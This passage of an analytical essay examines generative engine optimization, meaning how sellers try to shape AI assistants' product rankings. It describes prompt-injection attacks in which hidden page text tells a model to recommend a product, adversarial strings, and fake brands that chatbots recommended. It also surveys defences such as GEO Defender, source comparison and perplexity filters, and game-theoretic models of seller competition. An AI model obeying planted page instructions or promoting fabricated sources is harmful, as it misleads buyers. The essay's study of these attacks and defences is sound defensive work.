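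These studies use different engines, metrics and limits on editing, so their results are hard to compare. Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed a common evaluation in *Humanity's Last Choice* (October 2026), but they ran no experiments. They point out that a method allowed to rewrite a whole page will often beat one allowed to add only a sentence, even if its algorithm is no better. Their standard would therefore record which part of a page each method changes, how it makes the change and which signal it tries to strengthen, such as authority or relevance. It would also test whether the engine still serves the user well after the edit. Most GEO studies omit that test, though Wu and colleagues did check the quality of the answers.

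### What sellers do in practice

Besides rewriting product pages, companies commonly publish "best of" articles. The maker of B might publish "The Best Budget Laptops of 2026" on its own site, compare five models and rank B first. The article closely matches a buyer's question, and it has the recent date, prices and comparisons that Vishwakarma and colleagues found helpful. If the engine retrieves it alongside independent reviews, the model has to detect that the publisher makes the top-ranked laptop. None of the experiments described here tested how often models detect this.

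Sellers also want mentions on websites they don't own. Martinez describes work by Chen and colleagues suggesting that AI engines draw unusually heavily on such coverage. That study had industry support. It was also observational, so it can't show that a new mention leads to a recommendation, since products that reviewers like may get both more mentions and more recommendations.

Some ways of seeking coverage could improve the answers. Vishwakarma and colleagues advise companies to send missing data to reviewers and make independent testing possible. A reviewer who tests B can report its real battery life, which helps buyers whether or not B moves up. Other ways, such as planting fake reviews, feed the engine false information and mislead its users.

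An agency can easily impress a client by showing that a chatbot recognizes its product by name, even if the chatbot rarely mentions it otherwise. Martinez cites a study by Sharma of 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognized a startup's product 99.4% of the time when the question named it, but mentioned it only 3.3% of the time when the question described just the kind of product. Perplexity's figures were 94.3% and 8.3%. The maker of laptop F could likewise find that ChatGPT describes its product in detail but leaves it out of nearly every list of budget laptops.

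### Does it bring in visitors or sales?

There is little good evidence that GEO benefits those who use it. Martinez's survey found no technique that had a stable effect across platforms and over time on whether engines find a page or what users do afterwards.

The most informative of the few traffic studies comes from Watanabe and Nakayashiki, who analysed the logs of a website that had optimized some of its pages for AI answers. Visits from ChatGPT to those pages rose to 5.7 times their earlier level. Visits to the other pages also rose, to 3.5 times their earlier level, because ChatGPT itself was growing. After allowing for this growth, Watanabe and Nakayashiki estimate that the optimization multiplied visits by 1.82 (95% interval 1.31 to 2.54). A placebo test, which looks for similar jumps at times when nothing changed, gave *p* = 0.16. The optimization may well have helped, but an effect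 of this size could also be chance.

Martinez also describes an industry study by Zhang and colleagues, which reports 20% more traffic than in a control group after a company introduced an AI system for optimizing content on a large scale. The study gives too little detail about the groups and the statistical uncertainty to support a general estimate.

Page edits can't influence every answer. In the 45-day study by Schulte and colleagues, ChatGPT answered 57.8% of the repeated prompts without searching the web. A new "best of" article couldn't affect those answers unless it had already entered the model's training data.

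A rough calculation shows what a successful campaign might be worth. Suppose an online shop has 100,000 visits a month and 0.2% of them come from ChatGPT, the upper limit in the 2025 analysis of 973 shops. Multiplying those 200 visits by 1.82 adds 164. If 2% of the new visitors buy something and each sale earns the shop $50, it gains about three sales, or roughly $160 a month. At L.E.K.'s upper limit of 0.5% of traffic, the gain would be about $410. If an agency charged more than this, the campaign would have to bring in enough buyers whom referral figures miss to cover the rest of the fee.

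## How far can the list be manipulated, and which defences work?

The best honest rewrites in the product tests moved an item up by little more than half a place, so a seller who wants more may be tempted to cheat. The maker of laptop B could invent reviews, or add hidden text to its page instructing any AI that reads it to recommend B. Like an honest rewrite, both tricks change the text in the model's context in the hope of a better place in the answer, so neither the aim nor the channel distinguishes manipulation from optimization.

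Martinez instead proposes four tests that a change to a page must pass. The facts and their qualifications must stay true. Statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The page must inform the user and contain no hidden commands to the model. And the seller must disclose its commercial interest and not invent faults in competitors' products. The table applies these tests to three pages that the maker of B might publish.

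| Page | Facts preserved | Evidence genuine | No hidden commands | Interest disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product page, reorganized, with a real battery test added | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Best laptops" article, truthful but one-sided | Probably | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Product page with an invisible line telling the model to recommend B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The article in the middle row is the hard case. Suppose every sentence in it is true, but it opens with battery life, where B does best, and never mentions that A has a better screen. The maker hasn't invented any faults, and many buyers do care most about the battery, but the article still leaves out relevant information. Checking whether the qualifications survived doesn't settle the case, because a new article has no earlier version to compare it with.

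Visitors to the site can see the maker's interest in the article from the logo at the top, but that disclosure can be lost when an assistant summarises it. The assistant may say only that B "ranks first among budget laptops", so the buyer never learns who did the ranking. The engine could fix this by naming the publisher, although the "Sponsored" labels in the books experiment barely made the model less persuasive.

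Some sellers leave their logo off the pages they publish. In a CUHK Business School article, marketing professor Liao Chenxi describes how a brand may covertly publish a list of the market's top ten products that gives far more attention to its own. Even if everything in the list is true, the brand has failed to disclose that it published it.

### Attacks in the laboratory

Researchers were testing outright attacks by 2024. Martinez reports that Kumar and Lakkaraju showed that adding a strategically chosen string of text to a product's entry could move the product up a language model's list, though they used a fictitious catalogue and did not test a commercial engine. Pfrommer and colleagues raised a web document by about three ranks on Perplexity by planting instructions to the model in its text. In 2025, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr attacked several commercial systems. Their manipulation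 raised the rate at which an assistant recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. Some attacks on plugins, the outside tools a chatbot can choose between, made the model pick the attacker's tool up to 7.2 times as often.

These experiments established that the weakness exists, but they provide less evidence of how often a seller could exploit it. Pfrommer and colleagues gave Perplexity the addresses of the documents, so the planted text did not have to compete with other pages to be retrieved. Nestaas and colleagues worked with pages they controlled, and the products they attacked have changed since.

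Newer models still respond to text written for them. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three open models. For each question, the researchers collected ten web pages and rewrote one of them with each of seven GEO methods in turn. A reranker chose five of the ten pages, and the model wrote its answer from those. On average, 50.3% of answers used the rewritten page as a source, ranging from 45% with GPT-5.5 to 53% with Claude Opus 4.8.

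Li and colleagues call this an attack success rate, but the rate overstates the effect of the rewriting, because the models would presumably have used some of the pages unchanged. The word "attack" is also debatable. The rewritten pages kept to the facts of the originals and didn't need to contain any commands, so many would count as ordinary optimization by Martinez's tests. Li and colleagues distinguish attacks from optimization by intent, which an engine can't observe.

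Martinez also describes a harsher 2026 test by Jin and colleagues. They gave models from four families a ready-made list of ten products, with the target always last, and report that their method very often moved it to first place. The method could fabricate reviews, and it moved products much further than the honest rewrites did. The experiment left out retrieval, so it shows only how far text can move a product the model has already been given.

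### A hot dog champion and a deodorant

Outside the laboratory, people have distorted chatbots' answers without technical skill. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, did so for the BBC in 2026 and discussed the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He invented a hot dog championship for technology journalists and published a ranking that placed him near the top, alongside other journalists, some of whom didn't exist. According to it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were citing the ranking in answers to relevant questions in less than 24 hours.

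The marketer Deana Burke tried the same with a product. On July 2, 2026, she bought a web address for $11.25 and spent about an hour building a three-page site for Morrowen, a natural deodorant that didn't exist. She added one post on the newsletter platform Substack and left the project alone for 30 days. The newsletter Boys Club ran the story on August 5 as "the fake brand that ChatGPT fell for", and Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) covered it in October.

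About three weeks after the launch, ChatGPT began to recommend Morrowen. With web search on, it named the brand in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium, and listed it first each time. In one answer, it listed Morrowen above a real brand backed by clinical studies. With web search off, ChatGPT never mentioned Morrowen, so the recommendation must have come from retrieval, not the model's training.

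Four answers are a small sample. If ChatGPT named the brand only half the time, it would still name it in all four answers about 6% of the time by chance. Dataiads, a company that sells product-data services to online shops, adds that the four answers came from only two questions, and that the account's history or memory setting could have affected them. Burke also asked 13 more general questions, such as which deodorant is best, and none of the answers mentioned Morrowen. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) says that other chatbots also recommended the brand, but both more detailed accounts report that Claude and Gemini never did.

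Burke wrote no fake reviews. The site's claims were false because the product was fake, but a real company with a real deodorant could have published nearly the same three pages and passed all four of Martinez's tests. An engine that uses only the text has little chance of distinguishing the fake company's site from the real one's.

### Why questions with few sources are easiest to distort

Germain and Burke both succeeded on topics that hardly anyone else had written about. Suppose an engine passes the five best-matching pages to its model. Hundreds of pages answer "What is the best budget laptop?", so a new one has to match the question better than nearly all of them. But if only three pages cover budget laptops for reading sheet music, a fourth will be included however weak it is.

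Researchers invented a company with no website, customers or history and added it to the information that nine models received. Six of the models recommended it 94% to 100% of the time, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). When a question has few sources, little contradicts a false claim, so getting it into a model's context may be most of what manipulation requires. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a maker of luxury paperweights, spread three made-up stories about it, and concluded that the most detailed story tends to win even when it is false. He tested only one invented company and works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, but the finding is plausible because a detailed page answers more of what a user might ask.

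The model's training also matters. According to Dataiads, Burke asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini shopping questions about 8,700 times before launching Morrowen, and they named the brand Native in 81% of answers about natural deodorant. A new brand has to displace that favourite when the question is general, but there may be no favourite when the question is narrow.

Few people ask any one narrow question, which limits the harm from distorting its answer. But at Burke's prices, a seller can afford to target many questions. A hundred such questions, each asked by 100 people a month, would reach 10,000 people a month.

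This also happens outside experiments. ProPublica found that Google's AI Overview presented a Texas oil storage company as a notable winner of an award. The company is registered, but practically everything on its website appears to be fictional, including the award. Fake sites can also take the place of a real one that disappears. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped trading as a separate company after it went into administration in January 2026. Shoppers kept looking for its website, and fraudsters set up copies, some of which appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Android Authority, relaying a report in The Guardian, says that people who ordered from the cloned shops lost their money and exposed their payment details.

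### Keeping commands out of the content

The most direct defence against hidden commands is to stop the model from following them. An engine can mark retrieved text as material to read, train the model not to follow orders in it, and remove text that a human visitor couldn't see. Martinez recommends this separation of retrieved text from commands, along with limits on how much authority a document has over the answer. This defence has almost no effect on honest sellers, since they have no good reason to hide messages to the model in a product page.

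The separation can't be complete, because the model receives the user's question and the web pages as one stream of text and has to tell them apart. It also does nothing about pages without commands, and neither Germain nor Burke needed commands.

Li and colleagues tested a simpler defence, a fixed instruction telling the model to scrutinize sources that someone might have manipulated. The share of answers using the rewritten page fell only from 50.3% to 47.0%. With GPT-5.5 it fell further, from 45.5% to 36.4%, but the model's use of the other pages also dropped, from 90% to 72% of its normal level. The warning seems to have made GPT-5.5 less likely to use sources in general.

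### Comparing sources with one another

An engine can also check whether independent sources agree. One method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and combines the answers, so a single bad page has limited influence. Another, GRADA, reranks documents by their relationships to one another. Martinez reports that GRADA cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with a limited loss of accuracy.

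These methods work best where manipulation is already hard. If five pages discuss budget laptops and one of them is planted, the other four can outweigh it. But if the planted page is the only one that answers the question, the engine has nothing to compare it with. An engine could refuse to recommend anything that only one source supports. That rule would have excluded Morrowen, but it would also exclude every legitimate product that nobody has reviewed yet.

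It is also hard to verify that sources are independent. If an agency places praise for product B on ten websites, an engine that counts agreeing sources would count all ten, and would favour B more if its maker paid for more placements.

### Detecting optimized text

Engines could instead look for signs of manipulation in the text itself. The simplest check uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. This check can flag strings of odd characters, which have high perplexity, but not a fluent rewrite by a good model. In Li and colleagues' tests, removing pages with unusual perplexity left the attack success rate practically unchanged, at 50.0%. Martinez describes similar results from a benchmark by Nimase and colleagues, in which a filter for suspicious words or a perplexity check caught most crude attacks, while some honest rewrites passed both.

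Li and colleagues built a stronger defence called GEO Defender, which has two parts. One is a reranker trained to push rewritten pages down. The existing reranker gives each candidate page a score, which they convert into a probability *p*₀ of ranking first, and the new reranker gives it a probability *p*. The correction for a page *d* is

*r*(*d*) = log [*p*(*d*) / *p*₀(*d*)]

which is negative if the new reranker has demoted the page. Training compares an ordinary page *w* with a rewritten page *l* and minimizes

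−log σ(β[*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)])

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) and β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose β is 1 and the new reranker halves the rewritten page's probability while doubling the ordinary one's. The two corrections are then −0.69 and 0.69, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. In some training pairs the ordinary page is the original of the rewritten one, and in others it is a different page on the same subject. A further penalty keeps the reranker from changing the order of ordinary pages among themselves.

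The other part is written advice that the model reads before answering. A language model compares answers that resisted the rewritten page with answers that were swayed by it or ignored too many good sources, then revises the advice. The model that writes the answers needs no retraining, so an engine could use the method with a commercial model it can't modify.

| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of the other pages |
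|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The last column shows how much the model used ordinary pages, as a percentage of its use when no pages had been rewritten. GEO Defender's 94.1% averages quite different results from five models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 used more ordinary pages than they normally would, at 105% and 104%, while the other three stayed around 87%, close to their level without any defence. GPT-5.5's scores for answer quality hardly changed.

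The reranker provides much of the protection. With GPT-5.5, it alone cut the success rate of rewritten pages from 45.5% to 10.1%, while the use of other pages rose to 99% of normal. The written advice cut the success rate about as much, to 10.4%, but it lowered the use of other pages to 78% of normal.

Li and colleagues trained the system on only 36 examples from three of the seven GEO methods, and it also worked well against the other four. That is encouraging, but all seven methods are designed for engines without defences. A seller who knew that an engine used such a defence would test rewrites against it and keep the ones that got through, which could raise the success rate again.

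### Who gets caught by mistake

This benchmark counts every rewritten page as an attack and its demotion as a success, even though the rewrites stayed true to the original pages. If the maker of B hires a writer to make its product page clearer and highlight the real battery figures already on it, the reranker may treat the result like any other rewritten page, and it has learned to rank the older, clumsier version higher. The 94.1% figure doesn't reflect this harm because it covers only ordinary pages, not those of honest sellers who optimize. Li and colleagues acknowledge that statistics, citations and an authoritative style also mark good content, but they don't measure what happens to these sellers.

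If manipulation is rare, even an accurate detector could penalise mostly honest sellers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sellers' pages are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It flags 45 manipulative pages and 95 honest ones, so if the engine demotes every flagged page, about two-thirds of the demoted sellers have done nothing wrong. These rates are invented, and an engine's operator would need to know the real ones before demoting anyone.

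A strict filter against promotional text would probably hurt small sellers most. If it removes a large laptop maker's product page from the context, the company can still appear through dozens of independent reviews. A workshop that repairs and resells laptops may have only its own description of its goods, which is bound to be promotional. Martinez warns that a strict filter may penalize small publishers who legitimately describe their products, while a lenient one favours whoever can produce the most text. He therefore wants engine operators to report false positives and the effects on different kinds of seller, as well as the attacks they stop.

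Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that the retrieval systems of AI search engines filter out classic search spam but let through text aimed at the model that writes the answer. When filtering fails, companies can correct individual answers by hand. After the BBC published Germain's story, Google's AI Overview began to answer that no technology journalists are known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT apparently stopped naming him, according to Gizmodo. But these changes depended on publicity, and a seller who has distorted an answer about sheet music has no reason to publicize it.

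Checking a product against evidence outside the page's text may be fairer to small sellers than guessing from the page's style. According to Dataiads, Google Shopping requires a real product with a stock status, a price and an identifiable merchant, and Morrowen would have failed that check. A small workshop could pass with a photograph and an invoice, if the engine accepted those in place of the product codes that mass-produced goods carry. But the check would establish only that a laptop exists and that somebody sells it, so it would not catch the one-sided article about B.

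## What happens when sellers respond to the ordering rule?

A new filter or reranker changes how the list is ordered, which gives sellers who drop down the list a reason to adapt. A rule can therefore sort well when a company introduces it and badly a year later, even if the rule hasn't changed.

The assistant can't observe the quality of the five laptops directly, so it sorts them by a score based on reviews and product pages. While nobody tries to influence those pages, the scores match quality: 80, 79, 78, 70 and 60. If the maker of D then finds a style of product page that adds 12 points to its score, D takes first place with 82. Its quality is still 70, so a buyer who picks the top laptop gets ten points less quality than before. If every maker added the same 12 points, the old order would return, and all five would have spent money without improving their rank. In practice they add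 different amounts, so the score partly measures how much each maker has spent on tuning, meaning changes that raise a product's score without improving the product. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it.

### A game with two sellers

Suppose two sellers offer equally good laptops. First place earns a seller 50, second place earns 20, and tuning costs 10. If both tune or neither does, each comes first half the time and earns 35 on average, before tuning costs. If only one tunes, that seller always comes first. The table shows what one seller earns after costs.

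| | The other doesn't tune | The other tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't tune | 35 | 20 |
| Tunes | 40 | 25 |

Tuning earns the seller 5 more in either column, whatever the other seller does, so it is the dominant choice. Both sellers therefore tune and earn 25 each, although they would have earned 35 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Buyers don't benefit from the 20 that the sellers together spend on tuning, because the laptops are the same and each still comes first half the time.

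Before costs, tuning raises a seller's earnings by 15 in both columns, so it is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 15. That threshold is half the difference between what first and second place earn, so sellers have more reason to tune when readers' position bias is stronger. If second place earned 44, tuning would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 3. The threshold also falls if tuning is unreliable. A rewrite that secures first place in one answer out of five, and leaves the rest to chance, raises earnings by only 3. Most honest rewrites achieved little in the product tests, so some sellers may be paying more for them than they are worth.

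### Could sellers agree to hold back?

Sellers compete month after month, which might make restraint possible. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two content providers who repeatedly decide whether to manipulate a ranking. Each holds back as long as the other does, but after a single attack both attack forever. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next month. Restraint lasts if

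δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *Q*)

where *T* is what a seller earns by attacking alone, *R* what each earns if neither attacks, and *Q* what each earns if both do. In the game above, this gives (40 − 35)/(40 − 25), or one third. A seller who breaks the truce gains 5 once and then loses 10 every month.

Almost any business meets the model's condition for restraint, which is to value next month's dollar at more than 33 cents. The model also assumes that each seller can see whether the other has attacked, but Hu accepts that real sellers usually see only rankings, citations and traffic. Because an assistant's list changes from one answer to the next, the maker of B could hardly distinguish tuning by A from chance. A truce would also have to include every newcomer, who would have little to lose by breaking it.

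Hu also finds that a defence can backfire. Suppose the whole market is worth 1 a month, an attack costs 0.05 and δ is 0.6. If both attacks succeed, users lose trust and the market shrinks to 40% of its value. When attacks always work, breaking the truce is worth 1.175 in total and keeping it is worth 1.25, so sellers hold back. If a defence halves the success rate, breaking the truce is worth about 1.26, so they attack. Weaker attacks do less damage to the market, so sellers have less to fear from attacking each other. This is a weak argument against filters, though, because it requires a truce that sellers probably can't maintain.

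### Shuffling the near-equals

The assistant can change the sellers' payoffs. If it judges the two laptops near-equal whether or not the sellers have tuned, and puts them in random order, each seller earns 35 without tuning and 25 with it, so neither has a reason to tune.

This works only if tuning can't move a seller into or out of the tied group. Suppose the assistant shuffles every laptop that scores within three points of the highest. A, B and C are then tied, with D and E below them. B gains nothing by raising its score one point. But if A's score rises above 82, B and C drop out of the group and A always comes first.

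D also has a reason to tune, since seven more points would bring it into the group. Suppose the first four places earn 50, 20, 10 and 5. D earns 5 in fourth place, but in a tied group of four it would earn the average, 21.25. Under an ordinary sort, overtaking C would only raise D's earnings from 5 to 10. The shuffle therefore removes competition within the group but makes getting into it more valuable.

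The assistant could make the cutoff less sharp by letting a laptop's chance of first place rise gradually with its score. Each extra point would then raise that chance slightly, so sellers throughout the list would again have some reason to tune for a higher score. Any shuffle also leaves buyers somewhat worse off when the laptops aren't truly equal.

### When sorting by relevance worsens what people write

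Most search engines are based on the probability ranking principle, which is to sort documents by how likely each is to be relevant. This works well for a fixed collection of documents. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that the principle can be suboptimal once publishers choose what to write in response to the ranking.

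Here is one of their examples, adapted to laptops. Two-thirds of users ask for the best budget laptop, and one-third ask for a budget laptop for reading sheet music. Two publishers can each write a page for one group or a mixed page that serves both groups 90% as well as a dedicated page would. A publisher's payoff is the share of questions for which its page comes first, multiplied by how well the page serves those readers.

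Under a strict relevance sort, a dedicated page always ranks above a mixed one on its own topic. If both publishers write the general guide, each earns 1/3. Switching to sheet music would also earn 1/3, and a mixed page would earn 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. Neither publisher gains by changing, so a third of users find nothing useful.

Ben Basat and colleagues propose a rule that sometimes ranks the mixed page above the dedicated one for the general question, in this case 29% of the time. If one publisher writes the general guide, the other can now earn 0.47 with a mixed page, versus 0.33 with a second general guide. The total benefit to users rises from 0.67 to 0.95, or to 0.91 if both publishers choose their topics at random. Some users with the general question see a slightly worse page first, but the musicians now get an answer. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) warns that publishers'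 incentives have effects well beyond spam, which fits this example, where nobody cheats.

Another of their results concerns pages of different quality. Suppose the two topics are equally popular. The first publisher could write a general guide worth 1 or a sheet-music guide worth 0.95. The second could write a general guide worth 0.9 or a sheet-music guide worth 0.05. Under a strict sort, the first publisher writes the general guide and always wins, so the second writes the sheet-music guide and users get a total of 1.05.

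If the engine instead picks at random, with equal odds, between guides of similar quality, the second publisher is guaranteed at least 0.45 from a general guide, so it writes one. The first publisher then earns more from sheet music, where it has no serious rival. Users get 1.85 in total, because a tiny lead in quality no longer wins the whole topic.

With two publishers, the best possible total can be up to twice what users get under the strict sort. The coin toss lowers this worst-case ratio to 1.683. The toss applies whenever the weaker page has at least about 68% of the stronger one's quality. That threshold would be far too generous for a shopping list, since laptop E, with 60 points to A's 80, would count as tied for first.

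The proofs rest on strong assumptions. Most cover only two publishers. They also assume that only first place counts, all users judge pages alike, the engine knows how good each page is, the rule never changes, and rewriting is free. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) also criticizes the restriction that a mixed page must give both topics equal space. For shopping, the least realistic assumption is that publishers earn more exactly when they serve readers better, since the maker of E profits from a sale even if the buyer would have been happier with A.

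The strict sort also remains optimal when every page covers one topic and all publishers write equally well. Randomness can improve the content on offer, but the theory doesn't show that it usually will. *The Ranking Game* (Ben Basat and Kravi, 2016) provides some further support for randomness, with a simulation in which random ranking had advantages against publishers who stuffed their pages with search terms.

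### Does the contest ever settle?

Researchers disagree about whether publishers ever stop changing their documents, because their models differ. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves that under a relevance sort, publishers who keep making profitable changes eventually reach an equilibrium, where none gains by changing alone. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, assume that publishers also want to stay close to their original documents. In their model, publishers often reach no equilibrium under a relevance sort, and the constant changes harm users in the long run.

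A generative engine writes its answer from the same pages that compete for a citation, so a publisher who edits a page to match the answer can also change the answer. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, represent pages and answers as points in space, and treat the answer as a blend of the most relevant pages and the model's own knowledge. If only the page closest to the answer gets credit, there may be no equilibrium, because a tiny edit can shift all the exposure from one publisher to another. Rules that spread credit more smoothly can be stable, but in simulations the stable rules sometimes left publishers and users worse off overall.

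Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, simulated a market in which an assistant chose which of 100 websites to consult by reading a short profile of each. A tenth of the sites kept rewriting their profiles to win more exposure. After 60 simulated days, those sites had 48.6% more exposure, while the quality of the assistant's selections was 1.25 points lower than with fixed profiles. The profiles barely changed in the last 20 days, so quality would probably not have recovered with more time.

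The researchers then gave the assistant records of each site's past usefulness. A site got credit if an earlier answer to a similar question had cited its documents. It could lose its place if it had rewritten its profile and the assistant had repeatedly chosen it without citing anything from it. Selection quality rose above its original level, and the share of unsupported claims in the profiles fell by 43.8%. These records are harder to fake than profiles, but new sites don't have them.

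### Competing rewrites

In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how a page is affected when its competitors also use GEO. An engine answered each question from five pages, and the researchers rewrote from zero to four of the competing pages. An unchanged page supplied 20.0% of the position-weighted text when nobody optimized, and 18.0% on average across all levels of competition.

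Rewriting the page with a single technique usually helped at first. But once all four competitors had optimized too, the rewritten page did worse than an unchanged page had done before anyone optimized. The same thing happens in the two-seller game, where both sellers tune and end up with 25 instead of 35. Puerto and colleagues likewise found that gains shrink as more sellers adopt a method.

Sourirajan and colleagues also trained a small model to read all five pages and choose a combination of 15 techniques for one of them. That page's share reached 32.6% without optimized competitors and fell by only 11.4% of its value under the heaviest competition. But the page scored 4.9 for faithfulness to the original, compared with 8.3 without rewriting. The score doesn't separate invented claims from true additions, but the drop suggests sellers who want to stay ahead may have to move further from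 their original text. Competitors in this test didn't respond to the new rewrite, so its advantage might shrink once they copied it.

### When the platform also has something to gain

In the cases so far, the platform has tried to order products well. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a shop where the platform can also learn to rank products by what sellers bid for prominence. Six sellers decide how much to bid and how heavily to tune their descriptions, and an AI shopping agent picks a product. The table shows how consumer surplus changes compared with a fair market. Consumer surplus here is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

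| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Sellers' tuning of their descriptions helps consumers when the platform ranks by quality, because better sellers have higher margins and can spend more on it. When payment decides the ranking, weak sellers can buy the top places, where the agent's input-order bias favours them. Tuning harmed consumers only when bids alone determined the ranking, and it still helped them when bids had two-thirds of the weight.

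The agent in this simulation is a formula, and Affonso based its strong position bias on the ACES results. Most models in the more recent hotel audit had much weaker biases, so the real harm could be smaller than simulated. The benefit from sellers' tuning is also doubtful, because it depends on better sellers spending more. Burke needed only $11.25 and an hour to promote a deodorant that didn't exist. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, selections got worse when only the websites adapted.

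### Should the company keep its rule secret?

Secrecy makes tuning more expensive because sellers have to discover by experiment what works. In the two-seller game, suppose those experiments cost 8 on top of the 10 for tuning. The total of 18 exceeds the 15 that tuning brings in, so neither seller tunes and both earn 35. But a company with four laptops in four separate lists could spread the cost of the experiments across them and pay only 12 per laptop, so secrecy would deter only the small seller.

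Sellers can also learn a lot about the ordering rule without seeing it, by asking the engine questions and studying its answers. AutoGEO derived its writing rules this way. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, websites increased their exposure by almost half without seeing the selection rule or their rivals' profiles. Keeping the rule secret probably delays gaming more than it prevents it, though these studies didn't compare a secret rule with a published one.

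A secret formula hides favouritism. If the assistant's owner made a deal with the maker of B and quietly added two points to B's score, B would lead the list with 81. An outsider couldn't distinguish this from an honest judgment that B is slightly better. If the formula were published, the maker of A could recalculate the scores and find the extra points.

Publishing the ordering rule would also show every seller what to optimize. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) simulates a seller who sees the platform's current defence before each round of rewriting. Over five rounds of shopping questions, the seller's pages accumulated unsupported claims, and both the pages and the answers became worse than without optimization.

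Stricter penalties don't necessarily solve this. In Xu and colleagues' model, the platform's best penalty gets weaker as the signs of manipulation become more common in good pages. If good reviews also contain many statistics, penalising statistics removes useful evidence. The researchers add a reward for rewrites that make supported facts easier to find. A page for earbuds gets credit for highlighting an eight-hour battery life mentioned in the original page, but none for adding "industry-leading". With this reward, their defence beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points on their combined measure of protection and usefulness. But the check compares a page only with its earlier version, so highlighting a false battery figure from the original would also earn credit.

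An assistant's rule is also harder to publish than a formula, because an outsider couldn't calculate where B should rank even with the model's instructions and a list of its inputs. Openness doesn't always benefit users, either. Hu cites a 2023 analysis by Wang and co-authors of markets where users respond strategically to an algorithm. In that analysis, transparency could raise the firm's profits without making users better off.

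The company can, however, publish some parts of its rule and keep others secret. It can disclose whether payments affect the order, since knowing that they don't gives sellers nothing to adjust. It can also publish the odds of a lottery among near-equal laptops, because knowing the odds doesn't improve anyone's chances within the group. There is a better case for keeping the exact signs a spam filter uses secret, because they are more useful to a cheat than to a buyer. The company could still let independent testers check for favouritism by swapping the names of A and B while keeping everything else the same.

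## Can an ordering be neutral when some order is unavoidable?

A company that takes no bribes and filters out every fake review still has to list one laptop first. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein based a well-known argument on the same problem in a cafeteria.

### Five ways to arrange a cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003) imagines a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food influences what people take. She has to put the food in some order, so every layout will influence someone. She could choose the layout that is best for her customers, choose one at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether anyone would advocate the last two. They define paternalism as an attempt to influence people's choices for their own good, and conclude that some of it is unavoidable and that the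 useful question is which kind to choose.

In their later book *Nudge*, the director is called Carolyn, and her friends and coworkers make five suggestions, which Thrive Global's *The Cafeteria* reprints. Each suggestion has a counterpart in the laptop list.

| Suggestion to Carolyn | Counterpart for the laptops |
|---|---|
| Make the students best off | Sort by how well each laptop would serve the buyer |
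| Choose at random | Draw one of the 120 possible orders |
| Get students to pick what they would choose on their own | Put first what buyers would choose without the list's influence |
| Favour the suppliers offering the largest bribes | Sell the top places to the highest bidders |
| Maximize profit | Sort by commission times the chance of a sale |

The last two can produce very bad lists. If the platform earned $5 on each sale of A and $20 on each sale of E, the profit rule would put E first unless buyers were more than four times as likely to buy A.

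The third suggestion is hard to carry out, though it sounds the most respectful. Suppose buyers find all five laptops equally attractive but favour whichever comes first, as the readers in the books experiment did. If the assistant later sorts by sales, whichever laptop it happened to list first will stay on top. Thaler and Sunstein recognise this circularity, but they point out that a majority will sometimes choose the same thing whatever the starting point. For example, most buyers would probably prefer A to E in any order. The company could check this by showing every laptop equally often in every place, which cancels out the average effect of position.

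Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, stresses that people often form their preferences while choosing, without consulting a ranking they already had. If a buyer has never weighed screens against batteries, there may be no answer to what they would have picked without the list, so even a perfect experiment might not find one.

Thaler and Sunstein suggest two other guides for planners who can't measure welfare directly. One is to make people state their choice. An assistant might ask whether screen or battery matters more before it lists any laptops, but some people would rather not answer questions, and the question itself has to name one option first. The other guide is to pick the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. For laptop recommendations, the nearest equivalent to the opt-out rate may be the share of buyers who return their laptop.

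### Does inevitability excuse steering?

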